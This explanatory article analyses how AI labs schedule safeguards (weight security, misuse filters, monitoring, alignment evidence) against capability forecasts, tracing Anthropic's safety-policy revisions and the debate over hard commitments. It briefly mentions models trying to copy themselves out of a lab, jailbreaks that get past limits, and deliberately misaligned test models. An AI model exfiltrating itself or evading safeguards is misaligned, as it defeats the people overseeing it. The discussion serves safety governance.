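# Scheduling AI safeguards against a lab's own capability forecasts

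## What has to be scheduled, and against what

AI companies protect their most capable models with safeguards, including locks on the computers that hold a model, filters on its answers, monitoring of its use, and evidence that it behaves as its makers intend. Some safeguards take years to build. Several of these companies also publish capability forecasts, which are dated statements of when their models may reach a given ability. Scheduling a safeguard against a forecast means starting work early enough that the safeguard is running when the dangerous ability arrives. A safeguard's lead time is the time from deciding to build it to having it working. If the lead time is longer than the time left before the ability arrives, the safeguard will be late.

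Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published both a capability forecast and an assessment of how soon a matching safeguard could be ready. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible, "as soon as early 2027", that its systems could take over the work of big teams of leading researchers, or make those teams very much faster, in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The best-equipped spies in the world would try to steal such a model, and the strongest designs for protecting it put it on an isolated network with no outside connection. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". That period ends between May 2027 and May 2028, so the capability could well arrive before the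 isolated networks do.

The case is not clear-cut. Anthropic considers early 2027 the earliest plausible date, which is a weaker claim than a prediction, and the goals it expects to have met by then include only a mock-up of a secure research environment. By October 2026 its engineers had built prototype environments and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, but they had not focused on the matching physical security. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies, ties the ability to the protection more firmly. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), names a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for its design, which includes an isolated network. It aims to make that level of security attainable by 2028 or 2029, roughly one to three years after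 Anthropic's earliest date.

### Labs, weights and four kinds of safeguard

Frontier labs are companies that build frontier models, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) that a finished model processes. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

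The thief also escapes the lab's controls. Filters and monitoring run on the lab's own servers, so even good filters do little once the weights are stolen. The thief can remove safe behaviour that the lab trained into the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives this danger as the reason for guarding weights.

Security is the safeguard against theft and sabotage. Anthropic's page of changes to its safety policy (2026) lists controls it was planning in October 2024, such as requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Thiergart and colleagues say that many of the same security measures would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the lab.

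Misuse limits stop customers from using a model to cause harm. Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, and run classifiers, which are separate AI models that check prompts and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones.

Monitoring catches what the limits let through. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small, cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Labs can also monitor themselves. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models.

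Alignment evidence consists of tests and arguments showing that a model will not cause harm of its own accord. Anthropic, for instance, builds deliberately misaligned models to see whether its assessments catch them. Such evidence is hard to schedule because it is a research finding, which may be unfavorable. Anthropic (2023) conceded in its first safety policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible" at the time and might need technical breakthroughs.

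For any of the four, "finished" is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment backed by some thirty governments, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Labs respond by layering several imperfect safeguards, so the date that matters is often when the whole set is finished.

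### Thresholds and frameworks

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the three most common dangers in such policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the work of a lab's own researchers.

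A safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. One kind of link is a trigger, a rule that requires a safeguard once a test shows that a model has reached the threshold. Another is a safety margin, a gap that the lab keeps between its models' capabilities and the threshold so that work can start earlier. Google DeepMind measured its margin in effective compute, a rough gauge of progress that adjusts training computation for better algorithms. In 2024 it planned to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, using tests that a model would pass one such increase before reaching the threshold. A third kind of link is a dated goal, a safeguard that a lab promises or aims to deliver by a calendar date.

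METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September that year. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. It also committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. The company specified only its current level and the next, ASL-3. The ASL-3 protections, first activated in May 2025, guard against theft of model weights and misuse of the models for chemical and biological weapons.

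OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in which it undertook to forecast risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Google DeepMind's framework came in May 2024 and said the company intended to forecast when its thresholds would be reached and to prepare accordingly. Two of the three founding documents therefore propose scheduling safeguards against forecasts, and the other contains a fallback for when safeguards are late.

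The same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to Bengio and colleagues. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI says the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California and elsewhere, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was voluntary.

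METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine common elements. All twelve companies describe limits on misuse, eleven describe security for model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. None of these elements is a completion date for safeguards. The timing METR lists is how often a lab tests its models. Anthropic moved some way towards dates in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to include a roadmap of safety goals. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dated 8 July 2026 still has a section on the roadmap.

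### The RAND security levels

"Better security" is too vague to schedule, so many labs use a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. The scale ranks protections for model weights by the strength of the attacker they should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks sprayed across the internet |
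| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in attacks they can mount more than 100 times a year |
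| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ more in how much the attackers care about the target than in who they are. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as about a thousand experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved, and some SL5 measures may take years to put in place.

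Experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Specialists therefore dispute how much a lab gains by meeting the SL4 or SL5 benchmark.

The scale also covers only model weights. A lab's research methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and in July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate five-level scale for them. Each lab, rather than RAND, decides which models need which level, and does so in its own framework, sometimes with its own numbering. For example, the levels in Google DeepMind's first framework ran from 0 to 4, with level 4 corresponding roughly to RAND's SL5.

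### Planned gap and actual lag

Two measurements show whether a safeguard is on time, one for the plan and one for the outcome.

The planned gap is the planned completion date of a safeguard minus the forecast date of the capability it answers. A positive number means that the plan itself is late. An invented example:

- A lab forecasts that its models will be able to attack a power grid by March 2031.
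- It plans to finish the matching misuse filter in June 2031, so the planned gap is three months.

The actual lag is the date a safeguard was fully working minus the date the lab first said that a model had reached the threshold, or that it could not rule this out. To continue the example:

- In December 2030 the lab announces that its tests cannot rule the ability out.
- The filter is fully working in August 2031, so the actual lag is eight months.

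The words "could not rule this out" matter because labs often act before a danger is confirmed. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that new models could help someone create biological weapons.

The eight months in the example have three parts. Three were in the plan from the start, three came from an ability that arrived earlier than forecast, and two came from a filter that ran late. In general,

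actual lag = planned gap + how early the capability came + how late the safeguard was.

A lab with a planned gap of zero will therefore be late if the capability arrives a month earlier than forecast or the safeguard is finished a month later than planned, unless a change in the other date compensates. A negative planned gap leaves slack for both kinds of error.

How much harm a lag can do depends on which safeguard is late. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing one. A lab can keep outsiders from misusing a model by not releasing it until its misuse filter is finished. Holding back the release helps less when security is late, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training has produced them.

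### Four things an auditor needs

To check a lab's schedule, an outsider needs a dated forecast, a named safeguard, a completion date, and a stated consequence of missing that date.

The forecast has to put a date on an ability, as OpenAI's does in expecting automated researchers by 2028, a forecast Thiergart and colleagues cite. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would implement its framework by early 2025, "well before these risks materialize". This gives a date for the framework but not for the risks, so we can't calculate a planned gap between the two.

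The safeguard has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies, criticizes a developer for describing a security level as "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2. The developer had explained that it meant RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures, so an auditor would have little to check.

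The auditor needs the original completion date as well as the current one. Anthropic's study of isolated networks was due to finish its first phase on 15 May 2026. Ten days before that, the company moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into more general security work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves both dates, and without that record the phase would appear to be on schedule.

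The consequence is whatever the lab has committed to do if the safeguard is late. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was the strictest kind. The consequence in its 2026 roadmap is milder, since the goals are "subject to change" and the company will "strive to avoid" weakening them just because it could not carry them out.

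## Choosing the tie: a trigger, a safety margin or a date

Work on a safeguard has to begin at the threshold under a trigger, a set distance below it under a safety margin, and early enough to finish by a chosen day under a dated goal.

Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to develop and is meant to address a capability that will arrive in March 2031. The lab keeps training its models and starts work on the safeguard only when its chosen rule requires it.

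| Link | Work begins | Safeguard ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | March 2031 | March 2032 | 12 months |
| Safety margin that gives 8 months' warning | July 2030 | July 2031 | 4 months |
| Dated goal, correct forecast | March 2030 | March 2031 | None |
| Dated goal, forecast six months too late | September 2030 | September 2031 | 6 months |

The dated goal does best if the forecast is right. The trigger does worst, because the test comes a year after the last day the lab could have started in time. A lab that relies on triggers must either build its safeguards before any test requires them or be willing to stop.

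### Triggers

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around triggers. It defined the dangerous abilities, listed the safeguards for the next level, and set out what staff would do if a model passed a warning test. They would first check whether the next level's security measures existed. If so, they would switch them on and continue training. If not, they would pause training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

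- The test was too cautious. Staff would write a better one and update the policy before training resumed.
- The model was close to the danger level. Training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.
- The model was already past the danger level. Staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

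The main advantage of a trigger is that the lab does not need to know when the ability will arrive. A trigger also spares the lab from building safeguards against dangers that never appear. Anthropic made this a principle in the second version of its policy, which applies the strictest safeguards to the riskiest models and allows more freedom for the rest.

Under a trigger, the threat of a pause gives the lab a reason to start building safeguards early, but the lab still needs a forecast to decide how early. In September 2023 Anthropic thought that the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within "the next year or two", and it activated the protections twenty months later. It also committed to forecasting, before each training run, how likely the new model was to reach the next level. Those forecasts served only to inform executives and the board, and no safeguard had to be ready by a forecast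 date.

A trigger also needs a test with a clear result, and such tests have proved hard to build. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

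From October 2024, Anthropic's policy was to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was well below it. This rule avoids waiting for proof of danger, but it makes the date of crossing a matter of judgment. One of the thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

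### Safety margins

A safety margin gives the lab an earlier warning. The lab designs tests that a model will pass before it becomes dangerous, and repeats them often enough that no model can go from failing them to being dangerous between one round and the next.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (extra training on a finished model) and better tools. The policy aimed for a sixfold safety margin, meaning that a model would pass the warning tests with a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

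The margin had to be larger than the testing interval because a model keeps growing between tests. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the warning point at 100. Staff test it at 99 units and find nothing. The next test is due at 396 units, and this time the model passes the warning test. It is now well past the warning point, and it can grow only about 1.5 times more before it becomes dangerous. In general,

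guaranteed headroom = safety margin ÷ testing interval.

With a margin of six and an interval of four, the guaranteed headroom is 1.5. If the two numbers are equal, as in Google DeepMind's 2024 plan, it is 1, so in the worst case there is no room left. The faster effective compute grows, the fewer months a given headroom lasts.

Anthropic wanted the 2023 margin so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests, which may take a long time. It did not rely on the margin for time to build missing safeguards, since training would stop if the security measures were not ready. The margin was therefore meant to make the trigger go off in time. A lab that wanted to build a safeguard within the margin would need a much wider one.

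A margin in compute is only as reliable as the lab's predictions of what more compute will do. If an ability appears suddenly, the margin may be narrower than it looked. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one domain had not been set up to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not give confident predictions about the margin, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it accepted that it might later need quantitative predictions.

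Better prompts and tools can also make a finished model more capable with very little compute. Anthropic had no measure of their effect, so it used the number of months since the last full assessment instead.

A lab can avoid some of these problems by using an ability easier than the dangerous one as its warning. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic chose the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. It aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time its models could do this. Staff can observe such an ability directly instead of estimating danger from compute, but they still have to guess how far it is from the dangerous one.

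### Dated goals

To set a dated goal, a lab forecasts when the ability will arrive, estimates the safeguard's lead time and counts back to a start date. It announces the completion date and later reports whether it finished on time. Work can begin before any model shows signs of the ability, which suits safeguards that take years. Managers can also hire people and reserve money in advance.

The last row of the table shows the harm a wrong forecast can do. Dated goals have two other weaknesses. Missing a date has no effect on the model unless the lab adds a consequence, so training and sales can continue. A lab that sets its own goals may also choose ones it can reach, and so could meet every date and still lack the protection that the ability requires.

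Anthropic relies on publicity to put some pressure on itself to meet its dated goals. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. The report must cover any changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed.

A lab can combine all three links, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy that does so. METR wrote it for developers whose models are still behind the most advanced ones. It would work like this:

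1. The developer tests its models and fits scaling laws, which are curves that relate test scores to training compute. From these it forecasts how much compute a model would need to exceed each early-warning threshold.
2. It shares its estimates of when that might happen with an outside auditor every three to six months, and it sends periodic forecasts to its chief executive.
3. Once its models pass the early thresholds, it writes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) before each larger training run. The case has to show that the new model will not reach a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards, and a third party has to approve it.
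4. It repeats the full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches its model's abilities, it halts further development until it can.
5. It publishes a security roadmap, with projected dates for reaching each security level "in line with expected advancements in model capabilities".

Step 5 links safeguard dates to capability forecasts, as a schedule requires, and step 4 catches cases where the forecast or the building work goes wrong. But the scaling laws give an amount of compute, so the developer has to use its own training plans to get a date, and the sample is a template with blanks for the actual scores. METR warns that its measures for the most advanced models may not be adequate for the leading labs. Those labs most need such a forecast, but Anthropic had found that the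 science could not yet support a confident one.

### From fixed margins to public goals

Anthropic's policy began as a trigger with a safety margin and ended as a set of public goals. The first large change was version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, which dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise distance to a threshold, but it still called a margin "an aspirational goal". It also stopped using tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and instead required a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

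The company kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month one to six months. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to keep testing when they could have been improving their methods. The latest round of testing had finished three days late.

Instead of using a numerical margin, staff would make "informal forecasts" of how much test results might improve before the next full assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit the next increase in training to less than fourfold. These were sensible precautions, but an outsider could no longer calculate the headroom, because there was no margin to divide by the interval.

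Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Under that commitment, ASL-4 would have been defined before the first ASL-3 model existed. The company now said that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and it promised to review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic was still defining dangers ahead of time, since the same version added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two, but it said much less about the safeguards these dangers would require. It expected the new weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to describe them in a future update, so nobody could yet estimate how long they would take to put in place.

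Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic judged that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such attacks. A trigger can therefore fail to produce the planned safeguard either because the lab decides that a model has not reached the threshold or because it changes what the threshold requires. Anthropic published its reasons, but changing the requirement in the month it took effect makes it harder to say whether the original safeguard arrived on time.

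Version 3.0 replaced the old structure on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and no longer specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It kept the ASL-3 protections but moved stronger ones, such as security at RAND's SL4, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also introduced the roadmap for its own plans, and describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

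Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

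Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the pause. It has committed to delay development if it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The commitment holds until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

### The argument over hard commitments

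Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He bases his defense on a claim about why the old policy worked when it did.

Karnofsky's example is the defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its limits. Good defences needed help from teams all over the company. Engineers had to build classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partners that host the models had to run the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have its current defences without something like the policy. He gives most of the credit to everyone knowing that the goal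 was public and had the leadership's support, and less to the threat of a pause. If he is right, a public roadmap can also get teams to do this work.

Karnofsky says the old policy worked badly when its targets were out of reach. The higher thresholds seemed to call for security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business about as severely. Staff could gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect. The focus on model weights may also have drawn effort away from ordinary security work, which protects against many kinds of attack.

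Unreachable targets also put pressure on the company's judgment. Anthropic would have had to slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so it had a strong incentive to find that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. GovAI accepts the general point. It thinks Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause, or drop it openly. GovAI prefers dropping it openly, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added.

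That clause had been in the policy since version 2.0. If a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The old commitment was therefore never as firm as many people believed.

The critics argue that a commitment is valuable when it is difficult to keep, since a company hardly needs one to do what it already wants to do. In his two-part critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public aspirations make a company more likely to act on them, but argues that they are weak restraints once it decides it would rather not. He expects Anthropic to invest too little in precautions if it never has to stop. Karnofsky counts embarrassment and poor performance reviews as real penalties for missing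 a goal, but a company can avoid both by changing the goal first.

Mowshowitz's other objection is that no safeguard now stands between a finished model and its release. The regular compute checkpoints are also gone, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has made the strong argument for safety that it promises. This objection is right about most releases, but the policy keeps some constraints. Anthropic promises to delay when it is in the lead. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rival models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees it, must both approve.

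The same point about rewriting came up in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly defended the first policy, wrote that it had set clear conditions for a pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He added that the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law, which had become very unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who works on the online forum LessWrong, replied with the analogy of a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Few users would accept the answer that the policy had always allowed for changes.

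Karnofsky answers that Anthropic cannot in practice change its policy at will. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. The critics can reply that if the old policy was that hard to change, the difficulty was part of what made it binding. By contrast, Anthropic updated its roadmap within six weeks of publishing it.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka had long said that security against state-backed hackers was out of reach, and Mowshowitz quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Mowshowitz thinks it better to admit that a commitment will not hold than to break it silently. The evidence on the security targets favours Karnofsky, because nobody in the dispute offers a way for a single company to meet them in time. It does not settle what should replace them, since a lab could adopt a reachable trigger, backed by a commitment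 to pause, as easily as a list of goals.

Mowshowitz also reports a different worry, raised by Chris Painter of METR. Without a threshold that can act as a tripwire and halt development, danger may rise gradually without ever setting off alarms. Anthropic's experience with biology weakens this objection somewhat, since its tripwire led to months of uncertainty and no general alarm, although it did get the safeguards switched on.

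### Evidence that would separate the two views

The dispute is about which part of the old policy produced results. The ASL-3 work took place under both a public goal and the threat of a pause, so either could explain its success. Whether the work succeeded is also disputed. In his comments on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka estimates that about ten hours' effort will break the limits on any model, which would barely slow down a serious weapons project. This is a rough guess, which he says he made after about five hours' thought. He also notes that British government researchers took many months to produce a universal jailbreak, one that works for every question.

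The roadmap's goals are still public but no longer carry a threat, so it is a useful test of Karnofsky's and Mowshowitz's explanations. The most informative goals are those that would delay a product launch or need the same staff. Karnofsky's explanation becomes more likely if Anthropic meets these goals as originally worded and by their original dates, and Mowshowitz's does if Anthropic rewrites them while meeting the easier ones.

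We can learn little from the early results. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, but one was to launch some research projects and the other was to write an internal report. In May it postponed its study of isolated networks and moved the resources to general security work. Karnofsky would expect a sensible company to reorder its safety work in this way, and Mowshowitz would expect dates to slip, so the postponement doesn't favor either view. A delay that freed engineers for a new product would be far more informative.

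Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a real sacrifice to itself. The absence of such a pause would not refute Karnofsky, who never claimed that the new policy would lead to one. There is also no successful pause under the old policy to compare the new one with. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the old commitments would force Anthropic to stop at some point, but a prediction market on the question stood at about zero by the time Anthropic rewrote the policy.

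Another way to check Karnofsky's claim about distorted judgment is to see whether Anthropic has become more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, since doing so now has much milder consequences for the company. Its earlier and later decisions are hard to compare because the thresholds have also changed. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher and kept a higher one for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research again in July 2026. A fair test would apply the old definitions to new models.

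GovAI proposes a middle course that would itself produce evidence. Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for the goals on its roadmap, or require its board to approve any release above a set level of capability. Such promises are modest enough for a company to keep while its rivals race ahead, and specific enough for an outsider to see if it breaks them.

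## Finding a lab's forecast and judging how far to trust it

Setting a deadline for a safeguard requires a capability forecast, but few labs publish one that an outsider can put straight into a schedule. Labs give dates in safety policies, research plans and interviews. Some of these dates are predictions, some are goals, and some are only the earliest dates the lab can't rule out.

### Where to look

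The best forecasts to work from are in labs' safety documents, such as frameworks, roadmaps and system cards (published reports on the testing of new models). In these documents, a lab tends to use the same definitions for the abilities it expects and the abilities that call for safeguards, so an outsider can calculate the time between the forecast date and the safeguard date.

The next source of forecasts is a lab's research goals. A lab that sets a date for building something assigns people and computers to the work, so the date is informative even if it is optimistic. But labs usually describe the planned ability by its usefulness, as with an "automated researcher", so someone has to judge how close that is to a capability threshold.

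Executives' remarks deserve less weight. The wording is loose, and the speaker may be trying to attract investors or staff. The dates they give are often for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Filings with financial regulators would deserve more weight than remarks, because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. However, American law protects many forward-looking statements that carry suitable warnings. None of the dates below comes from a filing.

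### Dates from the leading labs

| Who and when | Ability | Date given | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Abilities that require ASL-3 | Within a year or two | Tentative expectation | Protections activated after 20 months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significant help for expert-backed teams making weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | The next few months | Possibility | Judged not reached in September 2026, under a reworded threshold |
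| Anthropic, 2026 | Automated R&D | Early 2027 | Earliest plausible date | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Goal | Reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal | Open |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2026 | AGI | 2029 | "Realistic possibility" | Open |

"Plausible as soon as early 2027" gives the early end of a range, which can be years before the central estimate, the date by which the ability is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose a lab sees a 10% chance of some ability by January 2031 and a 50% chance by January 2034. It could truthfully say "as soon as early 2031". If it plans to finish the safeguard for that ability in January 2034, it will finish on the date of its central estimate but three years after the early date, and there is an even chance that the ability will arrive before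 the safeguard. Anthropic gives no probability for early 2027 in its roadmap, so an outsider can't tell how much later its central estimate is.

Forecasts that say only that something might happen are also hard to score. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the more dangerous weapons ability under potential advances "in the next few months". In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model still could not replace the rare experts a novel weapons project needs. This did not make the February statement wrong, because Anthropic had said only that the advance was possible.

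Google DeepMind's date is the least useful for scheduling. Futu, an investor news service, reported that Hassabis had moved his date for AGI from shortly after 2030 to 2029. AGI is not a threshold in the lab's safety framework, so the date does not show when any particular safeguard should be ready.

OpenAI's dates come from an October 2025 livestream with chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Reporters differed on whether the dates were a prediction or a goal. The Information described "a very specific prediction" by Pachocki, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented the dates as an aim. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" them.

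A lab's prediction is what it believes will happen, and its target is what it is trying to achieve. Targets tend to be optimistic, but they can also be self-fulfilling, because the lab directs its resources towards them. A target is a useful deadline for having safeguards ready. A lab that is trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028 can't sensibly plan to finish the safeguards for it in 2029.

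OpenAI met the first of its two dates. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Two months earlier, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

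Much of OpenAI's published evidence concerns how heavily its staff use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work. By mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

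All of this fits the definition of an intern, who works under direction. An automated researcher would need much more of the judgment that people still supply, so meeting the 2026 date is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the 2028 one.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters usually choose a measure, fit a trend line to past models and extend it. The three common measures are benchmark indexes, task length and effective compute.

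**Benchmark indexes.** A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal tests and about 300 models, and explained the method in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

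The method, called item response theory, gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. In a common form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Since all the tests share one scale, analysts can compare models that took different tests, even years apart.

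Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. The record in November was 174, so at that rate it would reach 188 in November 2027. But nobody knows what score a model needs before it can replace a research team or design a new pathogen. An index can show that progress is speeding up, but it can't be used to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive until somebody works out what score that ability requires.

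Scores for the most capable models are also uncertain, because few tests are hard enough for them. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 162 on its own index, with a 95% range from 158 to 169. At the rate of progress on Epoch's index, a range that wide would represent about nine months, though the two indexes are not directly comparable. Anthropic's main concern about the method was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower a model's score.

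**Task length.** Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and find the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. They plot that length for successive models and extend the curve. Suppose a model manages eight-hour tasks and the length doubles every six months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 20 times longer, or 4.3 doublings. The model's successors would reach it in about 26 months. If the length doubled every four months, they would reach it in about 17.

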